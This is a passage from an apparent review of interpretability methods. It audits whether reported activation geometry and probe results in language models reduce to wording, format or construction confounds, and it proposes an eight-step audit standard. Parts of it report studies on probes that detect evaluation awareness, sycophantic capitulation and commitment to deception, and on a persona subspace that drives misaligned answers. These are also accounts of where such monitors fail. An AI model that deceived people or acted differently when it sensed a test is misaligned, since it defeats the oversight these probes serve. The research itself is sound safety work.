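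*AIPsy-Affect* (2026) offers graded scenes for emotions that are harder to express as a number. It pairs intense scenes with moderate ones, such as rage at a betrayal with irritation during a workday, and the scenes contain no emotion keywords. It supplies the texts but does not run the test. Because the wording changes with the intensity, a researcher would still need a static embedding baseline.

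### Controls for a steering experiment

A steering experiment can test the vocabulary explanation directly if the researcher adds other vectors for comparison:

| Vector | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Random vectors of the same length | Whether any addition of this size has the effect |
| A lexical vector | Whether vocabulary alone has the effect |
| The concept vector without its lexical part | Whether anything besides vocabulary has the effect |

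To build a lexical vector, a researcher could shuffle the words in the concept texts and the neutral texts, run both through the model and take the difference of means. Shuffling keeps the vocabulary but destroys most of what the sentences express. If l̂ is this vector scaled to length one, the concept vector without its lexical part is

v′ = v − (v·l̂) l̂

If v and l̂ have a cosine of 0.6, v′ is 80% as long as v. Adding v′ at that length shows how much of the original effect remains. Rescaling v′ to the length of v before adding it tests whether the remaining direction works at the original steering strength.

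Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, used controls of this kind in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models played two games in which continuing, for example by turning over another card, could bring a larger reward or a loss. The researchers compared each vector with eight random vectors of the same length, because some models responded far more than others to any added vector. Random vectors also disturbed questionnaire answers five to nine times as much at high strengths as at the standard strength, so controls need to match the steering vector's strength as well as its length.

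One set of vectors came from instructions such as "Flip as many cards as possible". After Kocielnik and colleagues removed twelve directions for task wording, quantities, answer format and agreement with questionnaire items, these vectors kept only 32% of their effect on behaviour. Most of the loss came from removing the quantity directions. Vectors built from the model's own choices in the games kept 74% after the same removal, but had only 7% of their effect in the other game. They therefore seem to represent a way of playing one game rather than a general taste for risk.

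The 32% could be too high or too low. Any surface feature that the researchers missed would inflate it. But taking more risk in these games means choosing a larger number, so removing the quantity directions may also have removed part of the concept. Partial RSA has the same two weaknesses, residual confounding and over-control.

The choice of outcome matters as much as the choice of vectors. Kocielnik and colleagues also built vectors from descriptions of adventurous people. These vectors had a clear effect in 31 of 40 questionnaire tests and in none of the 40 tests on the games. If the researchers had used only questionnaires, which resemble the descriptions, they could have concluded that the vectors control risk-taking.

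*Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (2026) reports a similar contrast for gratitude. At the highest strength, the average score on a check of whether the manipulation had worked rose from 3.85 to 6.19. A rating of concern, which the study treats as a more distant outcome, rose only from 6.07 to 6.56. Concern started higher, so it may have had less room to rise.

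A steering vector that fails to change a model's behaviour may still represent the concept, because the model may already show that behaviour. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) steered two models towards 53 traits. Both models already scored high on nine traits useful for completing tasks, such as resourcefulness, and steering raised these scores by an average of only 2 to 4 points on a 100-point scale. Subtracting the vector would be a better test for these traits, since the scores have more room to fall.

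## How often the findings reduce to confounds

Nobody knows how often the geometry reported in language models comes from wording, digits, layout or the researcher's own calculation. Estimating a rate would require running the same controls on a representative sample of published claims, and nobody appears to have done this. The available evidence consists of separate audits, most from 2026, and one larger audit of claims about decoding.

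### Why the audits do not give a rate

Researchers tend to audit claims that are famous or look suspicious. Suppose that 20% of all published claims are artefacts, and that an artefact is three times as likely as a sound claim to attract an audit. The share of artefacts among audited claims would then be

(0.2 × 3) / (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1) = 43%

This is more than double the true rate. Unreported results could bias the rate in either direction. Researchers may never publish a finding that disappears under a word-count baseline, and they may not mention the baseline if the finding holds up.

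The controls also differ in strictness. Nadaf's fixed answers rule out any difference in vocabulary, whereas the paraphrases in the study of Schwartz's values probably kept much of the original vocabulary. A claim that holds up under paraphrasing might therefore fail a test with fixed answers.

### The nearest thing to a base rate

Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, applied one procedure to fourteen public benchmarks. Seven ask whether a text complies with a rule or instruction, such as a limit on how long a company may keep personal data. The other seven ask whether a text is harmful. The researchers compared a difference-of-means probe on Llama 3.2 1B with a lexical floor from word counts. They called a benchmark degenerate if the floor was high and the probe did not significantly exceed it. The compliance benchmarks came out as follows, with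 scores as AUC:

| Benchmark | Source of the labels | Word counts | Probe | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniCompliance | Enforcement texts | 0.90 | 0.95 | Degenerate |
| DynaBench | Narrated verdicts | 0.98 | 0.78 | Degenerate |
| SafePyramid | Rule text | Over 0.90 | 0.87 | Degenerate |
| AIReg-Bench | Human experts | 0.96 | 0.94 | Degenerate |
| CompliBench | Narrated verdicts and metadata | 0.88 | 0.70 | Borderline |
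| FlexBench | Moderation labels | 0.80 | 0.83 | Clean |
| IFEval | Automatic checker | 0.57 | 0.63 | Clean |

Four of the seven compliance benchmarks and two of the seven harmful-content benchmarks were degenerate. If the fourteen were a random sample, the estimated rate would be 43%, with a 95% confidence interval from 18% to 71%.

Sadhu and colleagues call a benchmark clean if it could show an advantage for the probe, whether or not the probe won. Word counts outscored the probe on seven of the fourteen benchmarks, including two clean ones. On OmniCompliance the probe beat word counts but failed a stricter test that the researchers had fixed in advance, which required it to beat the best of several trivial baselines in at least 12 of 20 regulatory domains. It did so in 11. In 14 domains the best baseline was a sentiment direction built from film reviews.

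The confound seems to arise when the texts are written, because a writer who already knows whether a scenario is a violation tends to use words that reveal it. Deleting the explicit statement of the outcome from OmniCompliance lowered the probe's average score only from 0.968 to 0.952. Expert labels did not help in AIReg-Bench, because the style of the documents already revealed the answer.

The researchers therefore built a crossed benchmark of 200 sets, each with two rules and two scenarios. In one set, a rule lets banks run lighter checks on dormant accounts below $1,000 if they are personal and below $5,000 if they are institutional, and a second rule swaps the limits. The two scenarios describe a personal and an institutional account, each holding $2,500. Every rule and every scenario appears equally often with each answer, so a method that uses only word counts scores 0.500. The original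 probe scored 0.50 to 0.54 in three models, and the best probe retrained on these texts reached 0.67. A language model that reasoned step by step reached 0.85 on a subset, so the task is solvable.

This is strong evidence that the probe does not compare the scenario with the rule, but a degenerate benchmark alone would not prove it. The shortcut in DynaBench exists only within its test set. A word-count classifier trained on the benchmark's separate training set did little better than chance on the test set, so a probe trained on that set may not have learned the shortcut either. The probe was also simple, and the model was small.

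Findings about geometry could reduce to confounds more often than findings from decoding. A similarity matrix includes every feature in proportion to its variance, while a trained probe can give little weight to surface features that don't improve its predictions.

### Word counts against other safety probes

Three other studies compare probes with word counts. The table gives AUC:

| Property | Word counts | Probe on activations | Test texts |
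|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity and jailbreaks, Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.90–0.98 | 0.97–0.98 | Same kind as training |
| Sycophancy, Gemma 3 12B | 0.91–0.97 | 0.93–0.98 | Same kind as training |
| Sycophancy, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84–0.88 | 0.91–0.92 | Same kind as training |
| Commitment to deception, four models | 0.47–0.54 | 0.65–0.71 | New setting |

The first row comes from Lee and Kondor's *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026). At the top of their range, word counts without any activations do as well as the probes.

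In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) had a user contradict the model with a phrase such as "No, that's false." They then compared replies that gave in with replies that did not, after balancing the average length. In distinguishing the two, word counts scored within 0.01 to 0.08 of the probes. This is partly unavoidable, because giving in consists largely of writing things like "You're right", so removing that vocabulary would also remove the behaviour.

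The baseline matters more for their geometric conclusion. The vectors for giving in on facts and giving in on opinions had a cosine of 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. Baez and colleagues conclude that Gemma represents the two in much the same way while Llama separates them. But Gemma's vectors may be similar because it uses the same stock apology in both cases. Training a word-count classifier on one kind of reply and testing it on the other would check this, but they report no such test.

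One finding about deception did not reduce to word counts. In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) looked for the sentence in a model's reasoning at which it commits to deceiving someone. They stopped the reasoning after a sentence, sampled 50 continuations and counted how many ended in deception. They counted a sentence as a commitment if deception rose by more than 30 percentage points from the sentence before. They then trained classifiers on four settings, such as a card game and a used-car sale, and tested them on a fifth. Classifiers using word counts performed near chance, while those using activations still performed modestly above it.

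Those scores are not directly comparable with the others in the table, because word counts might also do well on deception if the training and test texts came from the same setting. A card game and a car sale share little vocabulary, so word counts from one setting were little help in the other. Averaged static vectors would be a stronger baseline.

### A tally of the geometry claims

For claims about geometry, the results of different audits can at least go on a common scale. When the control is a baseline such as static word vectors, the share of the effect left is

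share left = (model's score − baseline's score) / (model's score − chance)

The valence axis in Gemma 2 27B, for example, correlated at 0.72 with human ratings, compared with 0.48 for the input embeddings, so the share left is (0.72 − 0.48)/0.72 = 33%. When the control changes the texts instead, the share is the fraction of the score's original distance from chance that remains. Devbunova's standard probe correctly classified 99.4% of texts of the two kinds it was trained on, but only 51.1% across all four kinds, so the share left is (51.1 − 50)/(99.4 − 50) = 2%. A few rows use the nearest equivalent, such as the share of variance that only the hypothesis explains.

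The verdicts follow these rules:

- **Reduces:** the control leaves at most 10% of the effect.
- **Partly reduces:** it leaves more than 10% but less than half.
- **Survives:** it leaves at least half.
- **Untested:** nobody has controlled for the most plausible confound, even if the claim has passed other checks.

If the figure is a range, its midpoint determines the verdict. If there is no usable figure, the verdict depends on whether the control reproduced all, some or none of the pattern. A baseline must receive the same text as the model. Each verdict applies only to the control in its row, so a claim that survives that control may still have another confound.

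| Claim | Source | Control | Share left | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 models arrange emotions alike because of what their layers compute | Hollowell | Input embeddings | 0% | Reduces |
| Pain is almost unrelated to fear | Barenholtz | Static vectors, same subtraction | 0% | Reduces |
| A standard probe detects evaluation | Devbunova | Format crossed with context | 2% | Reduces |
| A difference-of-means vector detects evaluation | Noël | Randomly swapped answers | −16 to 30% | Reduces |
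| The main emotion axis is valence | Hollowell | Input embeddings | 33% | Partly reduces |
| Pain separates from other states | Barenholtz | Static vectors | 7–30% | Partly reduces |
| Names encode places and dates | Barenholtz | Static vectors | 27–46% | Partly reduces |
| Hierarchies form right angles | *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* | Meaningless categories | No figure | Partly reduces |
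| The second emotion axis is arousal | Hollowell | Input embeddings | 73% | Survives |
| The pain direction depends on who is hurt | Tagliabue and colleagues | Static vectors | 57% | Survives |
| Models share how context shifts a word | Hu and colleagues | Scrambled context | No figure | Survives |
| Moral foundations share a component | Reblitz-Richardson | Matched neutral texts | 95% | Survives |
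| A reckless persona is more than a style | Nadaf | Fixed answers, style subspace | 82% | Survives |
| An axis tracks expected success | Jiang and colleagues | Same sentences before and after training | 96% | Survives |
| Similarity of numbers follows size | Marjieh and colleagues | Edit distance | 85% | Survives |
| A context signal remains once format is crossed | Devbunova | No test on unseen sources | – | Untested |
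| Scenes without emotion words reveal emotions | Keeman | Keywords removed | – | Untested |
| Five model families arrange emotions alike | Jeong | No lexical control | – | Untested |
| Values follow Schwartz's circle | Abootorabi and colleagues; Jin and colleagues | Paraphrases; rewritten opposites | – | Untested |
| Morality and grammar share a direction | Cho and colleagues | Only test sentences crossed | – | Untested |
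| Personas lie along an Assistant Axis | Lu and colleagues | Translation, but no style control | – | Untested |
| Deceptive personas separate from honest ones | Mahadik and Skapars | Random subspaces | – | Untested |
| Traits are arranged as people see them | *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* | No lexical control | – | Untested |
| A trait's vector changes with the persona | *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* | No noise ceiling | – | Untested |
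| The same goal gives similar activations | Sen Sharma and colleagues | Different surrounding code | – | Untested |
| An agent's activations contain a map | Arghal and colleagues | No text-only baseline | – | Untested |

Of the 26 claims, four reduce to confounds, four partly reduce, seven survive and eleven are untested. Eight of the 15 tested claims (53%) therefore reduce at least partly. The figure for all 26 could be from 31% to 73%, depending on how the untested claims turn out. These figures describe one list of claims, not the whole field. Seven of the 15 tests compare a model with static vectors on emotions, pain or places, and they come from only three sets of researchers.

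The exact cutoffs make little difference. Raising the limit for "reduces" from 10% to 25% would change only the verdict on separating pain from other states. The choice of baseline can matter more than the cutoffs. If static vectors for the correct Wikipedia article counted as a fair baseline, the share left would fall to 11–12% for places and 2% for dates.

One verdict depends on a result from Tagliabue and colleagues about pain sentences in the first and third person. In the language models, the average score on the pain direction fell from 0.84 for first-person sentences to −0.07 for third-person ones. Among four sets of static vectors, the largest fall was from 0.68 to 0.29, and the score rose in two sets. Subtracting that largest fall from the models' drop still leaves 57% of it.

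The untested claims are concentrated in the areas that matter most for safety. No one has tested the Assistant Axis, or any claim about how values are arranged, against a static embedding baseline.

### Which confounds do the most damage

Grouping the 15 tested claims by the confound that the control addressed gives:

| Confound | Reduces | Partly reduces | Survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | 1 | 3 | 4 |
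| Numeric | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Formatting and style | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Construction | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Controlling for vocabulary usually shrinks a finding without eliminating it. Barenholtz got a similar result for places by a different method, removing from Llama 2's activations everything that static vectors could predict. This removed at most a third of the variance in the activations, but the share of variance in coordinates that a probe could explain fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39. That leaves 31 to 44% of the original share, close to the 32 to 43% left by the comparison with averaged word vectors.

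A fairly high correlation can also come from wording alone. *COMPASS 2.0* (2026), a study of psychological assessment, simulated people whose speech a program scored against 25 questionnaire items on depression and post-traumatic stress. Even when the speech carried no information about symptoms, the geometry of the scores correlated at 0.47 with the true structure of the symptoms. This correlation came entirely from the items' wording, since the simulation assumed that items with similar wording tend to measure related symptoms. Related values in Schwartz's theory may well have similar wording too.

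There is less evidence for formatting as a confound, but it produced the most dramatic failure, that of Devbunova's standard probe. Sadhu and colleagues also found a format shortcut in TRIDENT, a benchmark on professional conduct in finance, law and medicine. Word counts separated the two classes with a score of 0.999 because one class consisted of requests and the other of advice. When the researchers used responses for both classes, the score fell to 0.910.

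Construction artefacts are the easiest to detect, because a researcher only has to repeat the calculation on meaningless input. Sadhu and colleagues did this with random directions, searching for the best settings just as they had for the probe. The random directions averaged between 0.53 and 0.71 on the fourteen benchmarks, instead of the 0.50 expected by chance.

There is too little evidence on numbers for a comparison. The one tested claim is about models' similarity ratings rather than their activations, and Opitz and Michail found the opposite in embedding models. No audit of a claim about values, emotions or personas appears to have varied the digits in the texts while keeping their meaning fixed.

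## A proposed audit standard

Most of the controls missing from the untested claims require few resources, and researchers could run many of them on data they already have. The eight steps below are a proposed order for running these controls, which no journal or laboratory has adopted. They apply to claims that researchers present as findings. Exploratory work, meant to produce ideas for later tests, only needs to be labelled as exploratory.

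### The eight steps

| Step | Minimum to report | What counts as failure | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim | Kind of claim, model, layer, token rule and hypothesis matrix | An undisclosed choice made after seeing the results | An hour |
| 2. Measure the confounds | One RDM per plausible confound and its correlation with the hypothesis matrix | A plausible confound has no RDM, or its RDM nearly matches the hypothesis | No new texts; ratings for topic |
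| 3. Run baselines | The same score for input embeddings, static vectors and random vectors | A baseline does as well as the model | No new texts; little computing |
| 4. Adjust | Raw and partial correlations and a variance partition | Nothing remains, or poorly measured confounds could explain what does | No new texts; seconds |
| 5. Estimate the ceiling | Correlation between RDMs from independently written sets | The ceiling is too low for any hypothesis to score well | Twice as many texts |
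| 6. Permute the items | The p-value, the units shuffled and the smallest possible p-value | The result is not significant, or could not have been | No new texts; minutes |
| 7. Cross the design | Steps 3, 4 and 6 again, on texts that separate the concept from its main confound | The effect disappears or misses a bar set in advance | At least one more set, checked by people |
| 8. Intervene, if the claim is that the model uses the concept | Effects of the concept vector, random vectors and a lexical vector | The control vectors do as much | Often thousands of generated replies |

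In step 1, the researcher states whether the claim is about decoding, clusters, an axis or a whole matrix, and whether it includes the model using that structure. A decoding claim needs held-out accuracy and a lexical floor instead of the RDM scores.

For step 2, these eight confounds are a reasonable starting list:

| Confound | Distance between two texts |
|---|---|
| Token overlap | Share of tokens that the texts do not have in common |
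| Edit distance | Single-character changes needed, divided by the longer text's length |
| Digits | Edit distance between the numbers in the texts |
| Length | Difference in length, with a second matrix for combined length |
| Layout | Difference in line breaks, lists, headings and answer letters |
| Topic | People's ratings of how different the subjects are |
| Sentiment | Difference in rated sentiment |
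| Static embeddings | One minus the cosine of the averaged word vectors |

The random vectors in step 3 are meant to catch construction artefacts. In 2009, neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people, and a standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar test on a language model with random parameters. Without correction for the number of tests, the model's activations for 300 sentences from film reviews still appeared to correlate with sentiment. Several such checks need at most one extra run of the model. The paper suggests randomly rotating the activations at the layer under study, but this check would be useless for an RDM because a rotation leaves every cosine unchanged.

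Researchers can also test a new measure on artificial data with a known answer. Houghton and colleagues did this in 252,000 runs before relying on their method for splitting activations into word and class parts. When they set a part to zero, the method wrongly detected it in 5% of runs, the rate expected at the usual threshold. When they set it to 3% of the total, the method detected it in every run.

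In step 4, it is enough to split the variance between the hypothesis and all the confounds together, since a full partition with nine predictors would have 511 parts. Auditors should report the partial correlation twice, once controlling only for surface form (shared tokens, spelling, digits, length and layout) and once also controlling for topic, sentiment and static embeddings, which carry some meaning.

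If a crossed design is impossible, step 7 can use paraphrases instead, but they usually keep the topic, so the claim must allow for a possible topic effect. In step 8, adding a vector shows only that it can affect behaviour, while removing it tests whether the model relies on it. Nadaf did both with the reckless-persona subspace. Removing it from the activations throughout training on bad advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size changed nothing. Adding it to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. The removal also eliminated the narrow behaviour the training was meant to teach, so its effect was not specific to general misalignment.

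### How strongly a paper may word its claim

Researchers often describe a correlation in words that suggest a mechanism. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) compared the wording of 185 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them, using three levels of evidence: association, intervention and counterfactual (what would have happened in a particular case). In 53.5% of the claims, the wording suggested a higher level than the method could support. A stricter count, which excused conventional phrases such as "the circuit", gave 47%.

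These percentages depend heavily on how the annotators read each verb. Language models did most of the annotation and agreed only moderately about the wording. One model, given a fixed prompt, found a gap in just 41.9% of claims. Joshi and colleagues place "encodes" at the highest level in their codebook but at the lowest in their one-page checklist. They also stress that strong wording does not make a finding wrong.

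A list of permitted verbs would have the same problem, so it is better to tie whole statements to the steps a study has passed:

| Steps passed | Strongest suitable wording |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 6 | Texts about the same value had more similar activations than texts about different values. |
| 1 to 6 | The similarity follows the values more closely than the measured confounds predict. |
| 1 to 7 | The model represents these values separately from the subjects and formats tested. |
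| 1 to 8, including removal | The model uses this representation in the tested task. |

Researchers can still publish a study that fails a step, but they should report the failure and use the wording from the last row the study completed. They should also name vectors after the texts that produced them, at least until the study passes step 7, because a name like "security texts minus neutral texts", though clumsy, does not assume the conclusion.

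### Should there be fixed thresholds?

A universal pass mark, such as a partial correlation of 0.10, would be easy to apply but would mean different things in different studies, because the score depends on the texts, the noise ceiling and the overlap between the predictors. In the brain-imaging work on scenes, one predictor's unique share roughly quadrupled when the researchers changed only which categories they analysed. The 10% and 50% cutoffs in the earlier tally are useful for sorting past results but would have the same weakness if used as pass marks.

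Each study should instead set its own threshold before seeing the results. This is rare in at least one neighbouring field. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examined 16 sources that claimed a compressed model was as good as the original, and none had said in advance how large a difference would count against the claim. Hollowell listed the outcomes that would count as a failed replication but gave no numerical limits, so interpreting the mixed result for arousal depended more on judgement. Nadaf's limit of 0.30 on the overlap between persona and style is a better example to follow.

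A paper should report a probe's score and its uncertainty as well as whether the probe passed, because even a threshold set in advance can make a small difference look decisive. The probe that Sadhu and colleagues tested fell one domain short of its threshold, although an earlier calculation had put it one domain above. In the earlier calculation, a filter had accidentally dropped the sentiment baseline, and one domain had passed only because of a rounding error. The probe's average score was 0.952, against 0.925 for the best baseline in each domain, and those two numbers are more informative than either verdict.

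### An invented audit

Suppose a small team reports that a model "represents human values in distinct clusters". The team used 40 prompts, ten each about honesty, kindness, security and freedom. A language model wrote them in four batches, one per value. The hypothesis matrix has a 0 for pairs of prompts about the same value and a 1 for all other pairs, and it correlates at 0.45 with the activation RDM. All the numbers in this example are invented.

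**Step 1.** The claim covers clusters but not their use, so step 8 does not apply. The team chose the layer and token rule in advance. For step 7, the auditor requires at least half of the 0.45 to remain on crossed texts.

**Step 2.** The confound matrices correlate with the hypothesis and the activations as follows:

| Confound | With the hypothesis | With the activations |
|---|---|---|
| Token overlap | 0.31 | 0.48 |
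| Edit distance | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Digits | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Length: difference | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Length: combined | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Layout | No variation | No variation |
| Topic | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Static embeddings | 0.38 | 0.62 |

Topic is the main potential confound, because most of the security prompts are about passwords and burglaries, while most of the kindness prompts are about neighbours and illness.

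**Step 3.** Averaged word vectors score 0.38 against the hypothesis and the model scores 0.45, so the model's advantage is 0.07, or 16% of its score. Random vectors score about zero, which rules out an artefact of the calculation.

**Step 4.** The hypothesis alone explains 20% of the variance in the activation RDM. The confounds together explain 50%, and adding the hypothesis raises this to 51%. The hypothesis therefore shares 19 of its 20 percentage points with the confounds, and its partial correlation is √(0.01/0.50) = 0.14.

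Even this remainder is doubtful, because error in the topic ratings could account for it. Given the correlations in the table, controlling for topic alone would leave nothing if the ratings had a reliability of 0.60 × 0.55/0.45 = 0.73. Two people rated the topics, and their ratings correlated at 0.55, so the average of the two has a reliability of only 0.71.

**Step 5.** A writer receives a one-line brief for each prompt, such as "security: locking up a shop", and writes a new version without seeing the original. The RDMs from the two sets of prompts correlate at 0.64, which gives a ceiling of 0.80. The original score is 56% of that ceiling. The briefs fix the topics, so the ceiling includes the effect of topic.

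**Step 6.** Shuffling the 40 prompts 9,999 times gives p = 0.0001, the smallest p possible with that many shuffles. But the prompts for each value came from their own batch, and shuffling whole batches leaves the hypothesis matrix unchanged, so the original set fails this step. The rewritten set has no such batches, because its writer worked through the briefs in random order. It also gives p = 0.0001, so the batches alone cannot explain the clusters.

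**Step 7.** The auditor chooses ten dilemmas, such as whether a town should install cameras. Two new writers each argue every dilemma from all four values, which produces two sets of 40 prompts. Readers who do not see the labels confirm which value each prompt expresses. The auditor compares only prompts about different dilemmas, so a shared dilemma cannot affect the result, and shuffles the value labels only within each dilemma. Averaged over the two writers, the results are:

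| Correlation with the hypothesis | Original prompts | Crossed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| Averaged word vectors | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Activations, controlling for token overlap | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Activations, controlling for word vectors | 0.30 | 0.05 |

Only 31% of the original score remains, so the claim does not meet its threshold. Word vectors now fit the theory better than the activations do. The correlation of 0.12 is still significant (p = 0.003), but the correlation of 0.05 is not (p = 0.11).

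Most of the clustering came from the topics, and the small remainder could come from word meaning. A suitable claim would be: "Activations for prompts about four values clustered by value when each value had its own topics. When writers argued the same dilemmas from all four values, the clustering was weak (0.14), and averaged word vectors reproduced it." The paper should not refer to "human values" in general, since it tested only four.

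The audit added 120 prompts to the original 40. Writing them would take 20 hours at ten minutes each. Running all 160 through a model with a few billion parameters would take minutes on one graphics processor. If the team wanted to claim that the model uses these representations, it would need many more runs. Testing 11 vectors for each of the four values (the concept vector, a lexical vector, the concept vector without its lexical part and eight random vectors) on 40 prompts would require 4 × 11 × 40 = 1,760 replies.

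### Lessons from existing standards

The closest existing model comes from brain imaging. In 2014, the Organization for Human Brain Mapping set up a committee, COBIDAS, to recommend good practice. *Best Practices in Data Analysis and Sharing in Neuroimaging using MRI* (Nichols, Das and colleagues, 2016) presents the committee's list of more than 100 items, each marked as mandatory or not. The organisation's members approved it with 96% of the vote. The list includes the number of permutations and every comparison the researchers explored, even those they left out of the results. The committee also recommends defining effects by the task or stimulus where possible, instead of by a psychological concept. The rule above for naming vectors follows this advice.

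COBIDAS mainly standardises reporting. A study could follow it fully and still have a confounded design, so the proposal also defines what counts as failure at each step. *CONFIRM* (2026), a system for AI agents that analyse brain scans, comes closer to doing this. It has three standards of increasing strictness, for exploration, replication and confirmation, and researchers choose one before they see the results. It also stores the outcome of every check, so a reader can apply a stricter standard without rerunning the analysis.

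*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the control task, the best-known safeguard for probes. A probe for parts of speech may memorise that "walk" is usually a verb. To measure this kind of memorisation, researchers give every word in the vocabulary a random label, relabel the texts accordingly and train the same kind of probe on them. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang found that, for parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy.

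Later work exposed a weakness in selectivity, the gap between a probe's scores on real and random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored 74.5% on random labels, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. It was the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, but the study's other tests had suggested the opposite. *Probing via Prompting* therefore questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. Activations carry a lot of information about word identity, so a probe can easily look up a label that depends only on the word.

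Selectivity also doesn't rule out confounds. A probe that recognises tests by the word "choices" would do well on the real labels and badly on random ones, so its selectivity would be high. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, therefore overstates the evidence when it treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the property.

A control task is more useful when it targets a particular confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will help the model solve a task when inserted into another run. Activations from earlier positions help more often, so a probe could succeed by recognising position. The control therefore shuffles labels only among activations at the same position. All 50 probes still beat it, by an average AUC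 of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other. Shuffling values within each dilemma applies the same idea to an RDM.

Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before collecting data, prevents them from changing their criteria for success after seeing the results, but it does not address confounds the plan overlooked. Releasing the texts lets other people look for those confounds. Hollowell did not have Anthropic's emotion stories, and so could not tell whether differences from the original results came from the model or the stories.

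### Objections

The most serious scientific objection is over-control, which is why step 4 has two sets of confounds. In the invented audit, the grouping remained after controlling for shared tokens but not after controlling for word vectors. The test therefore could not separate values from word meaning, so it would be wrong to report that the model does not represent values. Testing texts that express a value through events, without its usual vocabulary, would be a better next step than further adjustment.

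Small teams may object that the audit takes too much work, and experience with long checklists supports the objection. According to *ARTEM‐IS for ERP*, a 51-item checklist for studies of brain waves had no immediate effect on reporting quality. *Age-preserved semantic memory and the CRUNCH effect*, a brain-imaging study, followed the COBIDAS checklists only as far as was practical, because full adherence would have required extra work such as collecting participants' IQs. Volunteers have been turning these checklists into a web form, *A checklist for methods and results reporting for neuroimaging studies*, but it is still unfinished.

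Most of the work in the proposed standard is writing texts. Steps 1 to 4 and step 6 require no writing, and shared software could automate most of them. Computing is rarely the obstacle, since Sadhu and colleagues' main comparison of twelve models in 20 domains took only a few thousand runs. A team that cannot complete steps 5 and 7 can still publish with weaker wording. Larger laboratories have less reason to skip these steps, especially if they plan to use the result in a safety tool.

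A team could also pass every step without understanding the model, by choosing confounds that it expects to be harmless or paraphrases that leave the important words in place. An outsider should therefore propose at least one confound and write some of the crossed texts. Even an honest pass rules out only the explanations that somebody tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the broader point that several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well. A geometry that passes all eight steps could still be one of many descriptions of what the model does. A further test would be whether the geometry predicts the model's behaviour in a new situation.
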